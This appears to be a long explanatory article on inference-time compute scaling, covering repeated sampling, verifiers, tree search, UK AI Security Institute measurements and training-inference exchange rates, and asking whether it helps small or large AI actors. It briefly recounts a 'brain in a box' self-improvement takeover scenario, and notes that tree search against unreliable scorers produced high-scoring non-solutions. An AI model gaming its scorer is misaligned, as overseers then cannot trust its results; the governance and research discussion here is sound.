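# Inference-time compute scaling and whether it favors small or large AI actors

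## What inference-time compute is and why it might change who can compete

Inference-time compute is the computation a finished AI model uses to work on a particular task, while training compute is the computation used to build the model. Since September 2024, the companies behind the most capable language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which read and write text) have improved results by using far more computation on each answer, a practice called inference scaling. Researchers disagree about who gains from it. If a model does better when it runs for longer, people who could never afford to train such a model may be able to get its results, but the advantage may equally go to whoever can pay to run it longest.

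### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for computing with them. Training sets the weights, usually in two stages. In pre-training, developers show the model text, have it guess the next word, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens behaviour that scores well.

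Developers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation on two numbers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's widely used H100, would take about ten years to train GPT-3 and more than six hundred to train GPT-4. Developers therefore run thousands of chips in parallel for months.

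Inference means running a trained model. The model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Each new token takes another pass through the model's weights, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the reply, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token.

In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares spending on pre-training and inference to hiring someone. Pre-training is like sending the employee through school and university, and inference is like giving them longer to do the job. An ordinary language model asked for a client report writes it in one go. With ten times the computation, it can write a draft, criticise it, reorganise it and deliver only the final version. Developers train reasoning models to use the extra time this way, by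 writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

### The price of entry

Until 2024, the usual way to get a better model was a larger training run. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier language models, meaning the ten trained with the most compute at any given time, grew about fivefold a year between mid-2020 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.3). It checked this rate by projecting forward from GPT-3. Fourfold annual growth predicts a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and fivefold growth predicts 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI*, still puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

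Spending has risen along with compute, but more slowly, because chips have improved. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016; the newer figure on the dashboard is 3.5 times. According to the dashboard, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. An actor with a flat budget could buy about one and a half times as much compute each year, while the frontier used five times as much. At those rates, it falls behind by a factor of more than three each year and more than a hundred in four years.

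Small actors seemed unable to compete, especially small secret projects. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on older ideas about sudden AI takeover, describes a "brain in a box in a basement" scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed a decade or two ago. In it, a small team with very little compute builds an unimpressive system that improves itself into superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. If capability comes from training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, such a team could not afford one. The EU's AI Act relies on the same link between training compute and capability, using 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute as its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

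The link has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that the fivefold trend describes the models with the most training compute, which are often not the best. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on many useful tasks, because OpenAI focused on the new post-training methods behind reasoning models. Epoch expects training compute to grow again once developers learn to apply those methods at larger scale, so the cost of entry may have stopped rising temporarily rather than fallen.

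### What OpenAI's o1 announcement showed

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), includes a two-panel chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. One panel plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute o1 used to answer. Both panels show compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Accuracy rises smoothly in both.

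A steady climb on such a scale corresponds to the formula

A ≈ a + b · log₁₀(C)

where A is accuracy, C is the compute per problem, a depends on the model, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute buys. Suppose b were ten points. Twenty more points would then cost a hundred times as much per problem and thirty would cost a thousand times as much. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy cannot pass 100%.

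The announcement also reports that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems on average with one attempt at each, 83% with 64 attempts and a majority vote, and 93% with 1,000 attempts ranked by a separate scoring model. On the fifteen-problem exam, the 64-fold increase in attempts added 1.4 correct answers, and the further increase to 1,000, roughly sixteenfold, added another 1.4. The three scores are not points on a single curve, because OpenAI also changed how it chose the answer.

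The announcement's tables show limits to buying capability with extra computation at answer time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same 64-way vote raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without o1's training in reasoning, improved only from 9% to 13% on the AIME with 64 attempts. The extra computation helped a lot only when the model had the right training and the problems were of the right kind. ARC Prize independently tested o1 on its benchmark of abstract visual puzzles soon after the release and found only modest scores.

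Even so, progress sped up with o1. Epoch AI reports that frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That gain reflects both better training and longer answers, and the index cannot separate their effects.

Inference-time compute may affect competition because it changes how buyers pay. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, while anyone who wants the benefit of longer reasoning pays again on each task. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares this to the difference between a stock and a flow.

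### Four kinds of actor

To see who gains, it helps to sort actors by the resources they hold rather than by their size, because a five-person company that pays for access may be using a better model than a national laboratory with its own cluster.

A *frontier developer* trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names the five developers that probably have the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Anthropic probably more than a million and xAI perhaps 600,000 to 700,000. These estimates are tentative and based on power capacity and press reports. The five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves a good deal for others to rent, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's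 compute has been growing faster than the total.

A *compute-poor developer* also trains its own models, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The term comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which gives the example of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic did in 2025. Companies like these can learn from frontier developers. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though it acknowledges that the o1 figure is speculative.

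A *team that rents a frontier model* trains nothing. It sends its tasks to the developer's computers through an API and pays for the tokens. It benefits from the developer's training run while paying only for the answers it requests, but the developer sets the terms. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A developer can also keep its strongest model for itself or for chosen customers.

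A *team that runs an open-weight model* downloads the parameters, which the developer has published, and runs them on chips that it owns or rents. Nobody else can switch the model off or watch what the team asks of it. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the capabilities index, a gap of about 8 points. Getting chips is harder than getting the model, because the team rents them in the same market as everyone else, and GPU rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is the enormous orders from OpenAI and Anthropic.

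Many of the developers that publish open weights are compute-poor, so a team running an open-weight model depends on how well companies like DeepSeek keep up.

### Two questions, two hypotheses

People who argue about inference scaling often answer different questions without noticing. Some are asking whether a small actor can reach a given capability on a few tasks, such as proving one theorem or finding one software flaw. Others are asking whether a small actor can lead the frontier or do frontier-level work in quantity. Suppose a task normally costs ten cents and a thousandfold increase in compute makes a hard version of it solvable. One solution then costs $100, which almost anyone can afford, but a million solutions cost $100 million.

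*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) applies the distinction to the theft of model weights. If most of a model's performance comes from inference, a thief who steals the weights to sell a rival service gains little, because he must still pay nearly the whole cost of running the model. A thief who wants a few answers about chemical or biological weapons is in a much better position, because more models become good enough for his purpose if he runs them for long enough.

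Leading the frontier is even harder. Epoch AI points out, in discussing compute-poor developers, that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer side more than the richer one. Anyone can run a model for longer, but the frontier developer starts with the better model and more chips. Under the formula from the o1 chart, if two actors run the same model and one spends ten times more per problem, that actor leads by b points, whether the budgets are $1 and $10 or $1 million and $10 million. The gap closes when both reach the maximum score, or when more compute stops helping either of them.

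One hypothesis is that inference scaling lowers the barrier to competing. It lets an actor skip the half-billion-dollar cost that Epoch AI estimates for a training run like that of xAI's Grok 4, and pay only for the answers it needs. The actor can also concentrate its spending. Ord notes that a user can spend a thousand times more on one hard mathematics problem than on an easy question, whereas a larger pre-training run raises the cost of every query. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. More generally, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a model whose training compute grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" one on a constant budget of $1,000, and concludes that, with diminishing returns to scale, their performance could converge even as the gap in compute widens.

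The opposing hypothesis is that inference scaling strengthens those who already have the most money and chips. When performance depends on spending per task, richer users get a better system. Ord points to OpenAI's decision to charge ten times more for the versions of its models that use the most inference. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 post, noted that o3, the successor to o1, had cost about $3,000 for a single puzzle at its most expensive setting, and inferred that even a stolen model would be of little use to anyone who was not very wealthy. In a reply to the post, the writer Gwern argued that a laboratory can use its inference compute to produce solutions that train the next model, keep the intermediate models private, and sell outsiders whatever it chooses.

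Both hypotheses could be true at once, with more people able to do today's hardest tasks while a few companies pull further ahead on tomorrow's. Whether that happens depends largely on how much of the new inference compute goes to answering users and how much goes back into training, which Ord treats as the crucial question.

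## How extra computation at answer time improves results

Both hypotheses assume that extra computation improves answers. The size of the improvement depends on the task and on how the user applies the computation. A user can let the model reason for longer, run it many times and pick one of the answers, search through partial solutions, or let it submit an answer, learn whether it was right and try again.

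### Longer reasoning

The simplest method, which o1 used on the AIME, is to let the model reason for longer before it gives a single answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can build on a partial result, catch a mistake or drop an approach that isn't working.

*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared single long chains with majority votes among several separate ones, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 competition mathematics problems. The long chain needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy. The vote could reach that accuracy 1.6 times faster, because a computer can write several chains at the same time but must write the tokens within each chain in order.

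Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, after inserting up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little reasoning and about 85 to 90% with long reasoning. With five distractions, DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer. The R1 result is weaker evidence because the researchers asked each question five times and ranked the replies by length, and some replies may have been long because the model was already confused. Claude Opus 4 also did worse with more reasoning when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, which points to length as the cause. However, they designed these questions to provoke the failure, and on ordinary arithmetic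 benchmarks the models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

Similar results appear in less artificial settings. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites a comparison of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and agent (software that lets a model use tools over many steps). A higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper also cites evidence that, beyond some length, one long chain does worse than several shorter ones with the same total budget.

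### Many attempts

Running the model many times on the same problem avoids dependence on a single chain. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so separate runs take different routes. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One run fails with probability 1 − p, two runs both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case there is at least one success, so

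P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 99% takes 459 attempts, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.01. For small p, the number of attempts needed for 99% is roughly 4.6 divided by p, so a problem with a p ten times smaller takes about ten times as many attempts.

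A benchmark contains problems of many difficulties, and its average score behaves differently from the score on any one problem. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical problems.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | about 100% | about 100% |
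| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | about 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Beyond ten attempts, each tenfold increase adds 23 to 25 points to the average, because it makes the next problem solvable. The average therefore rises in nearly a straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reported a similar line for o1, although o1 reasoned for longer rather than making more attempts.

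*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows this pattern in real data from 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average score approached 100% much more slowly, because a small share of the problems had a tiny p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For large n, the shortfall from a perfect score was proportional to n⁻ᵇ, where b is smaller when more problems have p near zero. If b is 0.5, halving the shortfall takes four times as many attempts. A team can estimate the spread of p from a modest number of attempts and use it to forecast the average score after many more.

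If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, more attempts don't help. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found something close to this case in *Large Language Monkeys*, an early study of repeated attempts. Pythia, a family of small open models, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training. The success rate of Gemma-2B, another small model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

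In principle a language model gives every possible text some probability, so p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is never exactly zero, but one in a trillion is no more useful than zero. Repeated failures also cannot show whether p is effectively zero or just small. If p were 0.03%, the first 10,000 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, even though a success would be likely within the next 10,000.

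### Finding the correct answer

A correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is useful only if the user can identify it. This requires a verifier, which can be a program that tests each answer, a second model that scores it, or a vote among the attempts.

Brown and colleagues ran the open model Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems and found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra attempts produced correct answers that the selection methods did not select.

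If the correct answer appears in 1% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 5%, voting will choose the wrong answer, and more attempts make that more certain. A verifier that judges each answer separately can find the rare correct one, but only if it seldom accepts wrong ones. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts about 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't change that. If it accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, about 91% of the accepted answers are right.

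Software tests are useful verifiers but less exact than proof checkers, which are nearly perfect. Brown and colleagues had one model attempt each of a set of real software issues 250 times and checked the attempts with the projects' own tests, which raised the share of issues solved from 15.9% to 56%. But for 11.3% of the issues, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In their programming contest data, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

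Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that a majority vote among eight attempts scored 35.7% on BrowseComp, a benchmark where models search the web for hard-to-find facts. Using a verifier to weight the votes raised the score to 45% with only about 100 extra tool calls. For cases where a full check takes a lot of resources, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) propose in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* to rank the attempts with a score that is easy to compute, then fully check only promising ones until one passes. They prove that the expected resource use stays within a constant factor of the minimum possible, provided that attempts with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores.

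### Tree search

In tree search, the verifier scores unfinished solutions. In beam search, which is one type of tree search, the model writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the program discards the weakest. The model then writes several continuations of each remaining step, and the cycle repeats until there are complete solutions to choose from. Lookahead search writes several steps ahead before it scores each option.

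Game-playing programs have used extra computation at answer time for decades. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes how IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest Go moves and another to judge positions, and it reached superhuman play while examining far fewer positions. The rules of a game limit the possible moves and determine who won, whereas a step in a written argument has far more alternatives and often can be judged only by another model's opinion.

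*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens to search when the scores that guide it are unreliable. On competition mathematics problems, beam search beat independent attempts when the budget was small and often fell behind them when it was large. Lookahead search, the most powerful method, did worst. Search could produce a high-scoring solution without solving the problem, for example by adding repetitive steps at the end or cutting the solution down to a step or two. Beam search helped most on questions of medium difficulty. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

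### Submitting again with feedback

A model can also submit an answer, get outside feedback such as an error message, a failed test or a plain "incorrect", and use it in the next attempt. Because the model can still see its earlier attempts, it can avoid repeating known mistakes, so its chance of success may rise with each attempt. The process stops when an answer passes or the budget runs out.

A model needs outside feedback to correct its own answers. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, models that try to correct themselves without it rarely reason any better and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. Snell and colleagues trained a model specifically to revise its work, but it still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so they had to add a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions. Feedback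 can also reward guessing. A model told "incorrect" three times on a four-option question can find the answer by elimination without understanding it.

### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measured these methods on recent models in June 2026. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow, capping each run at 5 to 30 million tokens on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers added existing results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks, which covered an overlapping group of models and had caps of 50 and 100 million tokens.

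Each of the six models made ten runs at every task. In five of those runs, the software reported whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software stopped the run if the model kept submitting the same answer. When a run grew too long for the model to read in full, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

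The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that testers usually allow and the study's cap. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget. This figure is only a rough guide, partly because the usual limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench count only the tokens the model writes, while the caps also count the tokens it reads.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
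|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
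| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Testers already allow large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the study extended them by less than a factor of two, and the small gains it found there can understate how much extra computation helps with software. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the cap, and the gain per tenfold increase in tokens was not far below FrontierMath's. SWE-Bench Pro looks much closer to a plateau. HealthBench scores leveled off almost immediately, with hundreds of times more tokens adding a third of a point.

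In cybersecurity, all ten models the institute tested on 71 hacking puzzles were also still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a single long exercise that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving at a low level, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, had stopped at a high one.

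McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the benefit of extra time depends less on the subject than on whether the task lets the model use that time to search, run tools, check its work or revise it. A model gets feedback on each attempt when it can run code to solve a mathematics problem or is trying to break into a computer. It gets much less when it answers a medical question from memory. OpenAI's o1 results fit this account, since voting among many attempts helped far more on the AIME than on graduate-level science questions.

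Repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath and up to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, measured from the first submission to the best result. Feedback on whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the models got 90% of the gain within three or four submissions. Without feedback, more than nine in ten runs on these benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating itself, often with most of the budget unused.

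The researchers also compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the maximum budget, the ten short runs did better on average on every benchmark. The advantage was 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On those last three, splitting the budget helped only near the top of the budget range, because a run needs millions of tokens to make meaningful progress. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a user would have no automatic way to tell which of the ten answers was right.

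The results are best read as an upper estimate of what a user would get, partly because the study credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had not identified which one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Other runs included feedback from someone who already knew the answer, which is realistic for code that has tests but not for an open research question.

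The evidence for the largest gain is thin. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each is worth more than 8 points and the average gain is between one and two extra problems. The margin of error is almost as large as the gain, and some of these public problems may have been in newer models' training data. On the other hand, the study deliberately used one simple scaffold, and better software might have got more out of the same tokens.

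Another language model graded the answers on Humanity's Last Exam, so some of the gains from extra attempts could also come from grading errors. If the grader passes a single wrong answer with probability f, the chance that it passes at least one of N wrong answers is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, the same formula as for repeated attempts. The researchers checked the grader against two stronger models and found one wrong pass in 2,186. At that rate, the chance of a false success is about 0.5% in ten attempts and 4.9% in a hundred, which is too low to explain the gains they measured.

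### Why newer models gain more from large budgets

Newer models reached higher scores at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. On the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they started solving tasks. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving.

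McFadyen and colleagues asked whether newer models solve new tasks, solve the same tasks more reliably or solve them with fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. They estimated that, between the oldest and newest models, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking puzzles and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks already within reach, the share of runs that succeeded rose by 60 points on FrontierMath, 10 to 22 on the hacking puzzles and the software benchmarks, and 22 on Humanity's Last Exam. Token use fell less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking puzzles and about four-fifths as many on SWE-Bench Pro, but token use did not clearly fall on FrontierMath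 or Humanity's Last Exam.

In the formula, spending more increases n, and using a better model raises p. These effects reinforce each other because extra attempts help most on problems where p is small but not negligible, and a new model moves many problems into that range.

Long tasks magnify differences in p. Suppose a task has 32 steps, like the simulated network attack, and a run fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task in 19% of runs, so 22 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. At 90% per step, it completes 3.4% of runs and needs about 130 attempts for the same chance. At 80%, it completes less than 0.1% of runs and needs about 5,800. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the real differences are smaller, but newer models are also better at repairing mistakes.

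### A large budget and an older model

For an actor who can pay for tokens but has only an older model, the results depend on the task. Where newer models have hardly improved, as on HealthBench, the actor loses little and doesn't need a large budget. On tasks that the older model solves occasionally and a program can check, such as many programming tasks and formal proofs, spending more on tokens can make up for part of the difference in quality. In the institute's study, older models also gained more than newer ones from splitting their budget among several runs, though with six models this is only a tendency. Such an actor would probably do better with many moderately long attempts than with one very long one, as long as each attempt gets enough tokens to make progress.

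On the hardest tasks, a large budget may not improve results. An actor who kept paying for Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5 on FrontierMath would have reached a plateau while actors with newer models were still gaining, so equal extra spending would have widened the gap. With a good verifier, an actor can find out fairly cheaply whether more spending is likely to help by making a few hundred attempts. If several succeed, the formula gives a reasonable estimate of what more attempts will cost. If none succeed, the next thousand may be wasted, and a better model is likely to be worth more than a larger budget.

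## How much training can be replaced by inference

Researchers measure how much inference can replace training by comparing two models that reach the same score, one with more training compute and the other with more inference compute per task. The comparison gives an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute.

### The exchange rate and equal-capability curves

Suppose a developer trains a model with a tenth of a rival's training compute, and the model matches the rival's when it uses 15 times as much compute on each task. The developer has saved one order of magnitude of training, meaning a factor of ten, and pays log₁₀(15), or about 1.2, orders of magnitude more for inference. Call that number ρ. If it stays constant over larger gaps, then

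I₂ / I₁ = (T₁ / T₂)^ρ

where T₁ and I₁ are the larger model's training compute and inference compute per task, and T₂ and I₂ are the smaller model's. For a hundredfold gap in training, the smaller model needs 100 times as much inference if ρ is 1, about 250 times as much if ρ is 1.2, and 1,000 times as much if ρ is 1.5.

A graph can show where the formula stops working. Its horizontal axis is training compute, its vertical axis is inference compute per task, both are logarithmic, and the curve joins every combination that scores, say, 70% on a benchmark. In the middle, the curve slopes downwards because a better-trained model needs less inference. Towards the left, it steepens until it is vertical, because a model with too little training plateaus below 70% however much inference it uses. Towards the right, it flattens, because even a very well-trained model has to write its answer once.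 A developer can exchange one kind of compute for the other only along the slope, and the length of that slope is the span of the trade-off.

### Estimates from before reasoning models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made the first measurement by training about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method that combines self-play with tree search. On the largest board, Jones varied the size of the search at playing time from 1 position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a network to play equally well with about 15 times less search, until the search was down to one position. Jones had not expected training and search to substitute for each other so easily. He suggests this is because a search has to improve play in only one position, while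 training has to improve it across all the positions that might come up.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of Epoch AI looked for similar tradeoffs elsewhere. They studied several techniques, including tree search and repeated attempts, and concluded that the rate of exchange depends on the kind of task. For most language tasks, they expected a developer to save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two more orders of magnitude of inference compute. They excluded tasks that need specific facts or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. For tasks that need a series of reasoning steps or break into easier parts, they expected savings of about two orders of magnitude in training for two to three more in inference. For tasks where a program can check answers with little compute, such as code and formal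 proofs, they thought savings of three to four might be possible for five to six more in inference.

The last estimate is the weakest. It rests on results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, and on a curve that Villalobos and Atkinson extended over twice the range of their data. On easier mathematics problems, they found that scores levelled off even with unlimited attempts. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of the programs it had written, extra inference could replace only about one order of magnitude of training compute, and this took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

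The rate at which inference could replace training varied even within one game. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiments and found that weak players needed about 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference to replace one order of magnitude of training. Strong players needed only 1.1 orders of magnitude more inference to replace 1.6 of training. Near perfect play, the two were no longer interchangeable, because a larger network could not reach perfection without search. A single value of ρ is therefore an average over a curve, and it may be wrong at the performance level a particular developer cares about.

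### Ord's rule of thumb

In early 2025 Toby Ord condensed these results into a formula, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of his paper on governance:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The 0.7 is within the range of 0.5 to 1 that he took from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson. Its inverse gives a ρ of about 1.4, so a developer who cuts pre-training tenfold needs about 27 times as much inference. The agreement among the three is weaker support than it looks because Villalobos and Atkinson reused Jones's data.

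The assumed exchange rate between training and inference matters when the training gap is large. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which argues that small budgets will catch up, interprets Villalobos and Atkinson as proposing a one-for-one trade, in which doubling training and halving inference leaves performance unchanged. On that reading, making up for a hundredfold gap in training takes 100 times as much inference, compared with about 700 times as much under Ord's rule.

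Ord's formula covers only pre-training. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates a different rate for reinforcement learning from the chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement. A hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's AIME accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from inference was about twice as large, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves accuracy only about as much as a threefold increase in inference.

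A developer short of compute for reinforcement learning loses less than one short of compute for pre-training, as long as it does some reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models needed only about 1% more training compute than the models they were built from, and that this let them make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, since they come mostly from a few OpenAI charts, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the first one.

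### A test on recent models

Most of these estimates predate reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the same trade-off in newer data. He did the work as a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The proposal relies on limits to training compute, which would be undermined if inference could replace training without limit.

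Ruiloba Portilla collected scores and token counts that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published for many models on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He added training-compute figures from Epoch AI, which are estimates for most closed models. He sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He repeated this for groups of models with similar training compute and for models released in the same half-year.

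In every half-year, scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off or fell. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens. On three of the four benchmarks, the token budget that gave the best score tended to grow over time. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget.

To estimate the exchange rate, he compared two groups of models, one trained with about ten times as much compute as the other, at a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond. The larger models needed 111,300 tokens for the benchmark and the smaller ones 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with the older estimates, but the ratio is about 14, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude; 1.4 would be a ratio of 25. The corrected figure still falls within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave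 and matches Jones's result for Hex.

| Setting | Extra inference that offsets a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|
| Hex, with tree search | 15 times |
| Most language tasks, 2023 estimate | 10 to 100 times |
| Programming contests, ten submissions | 28 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times |
| GPQA Diamond at 70%, recent models | 14 times, counted in tokens |

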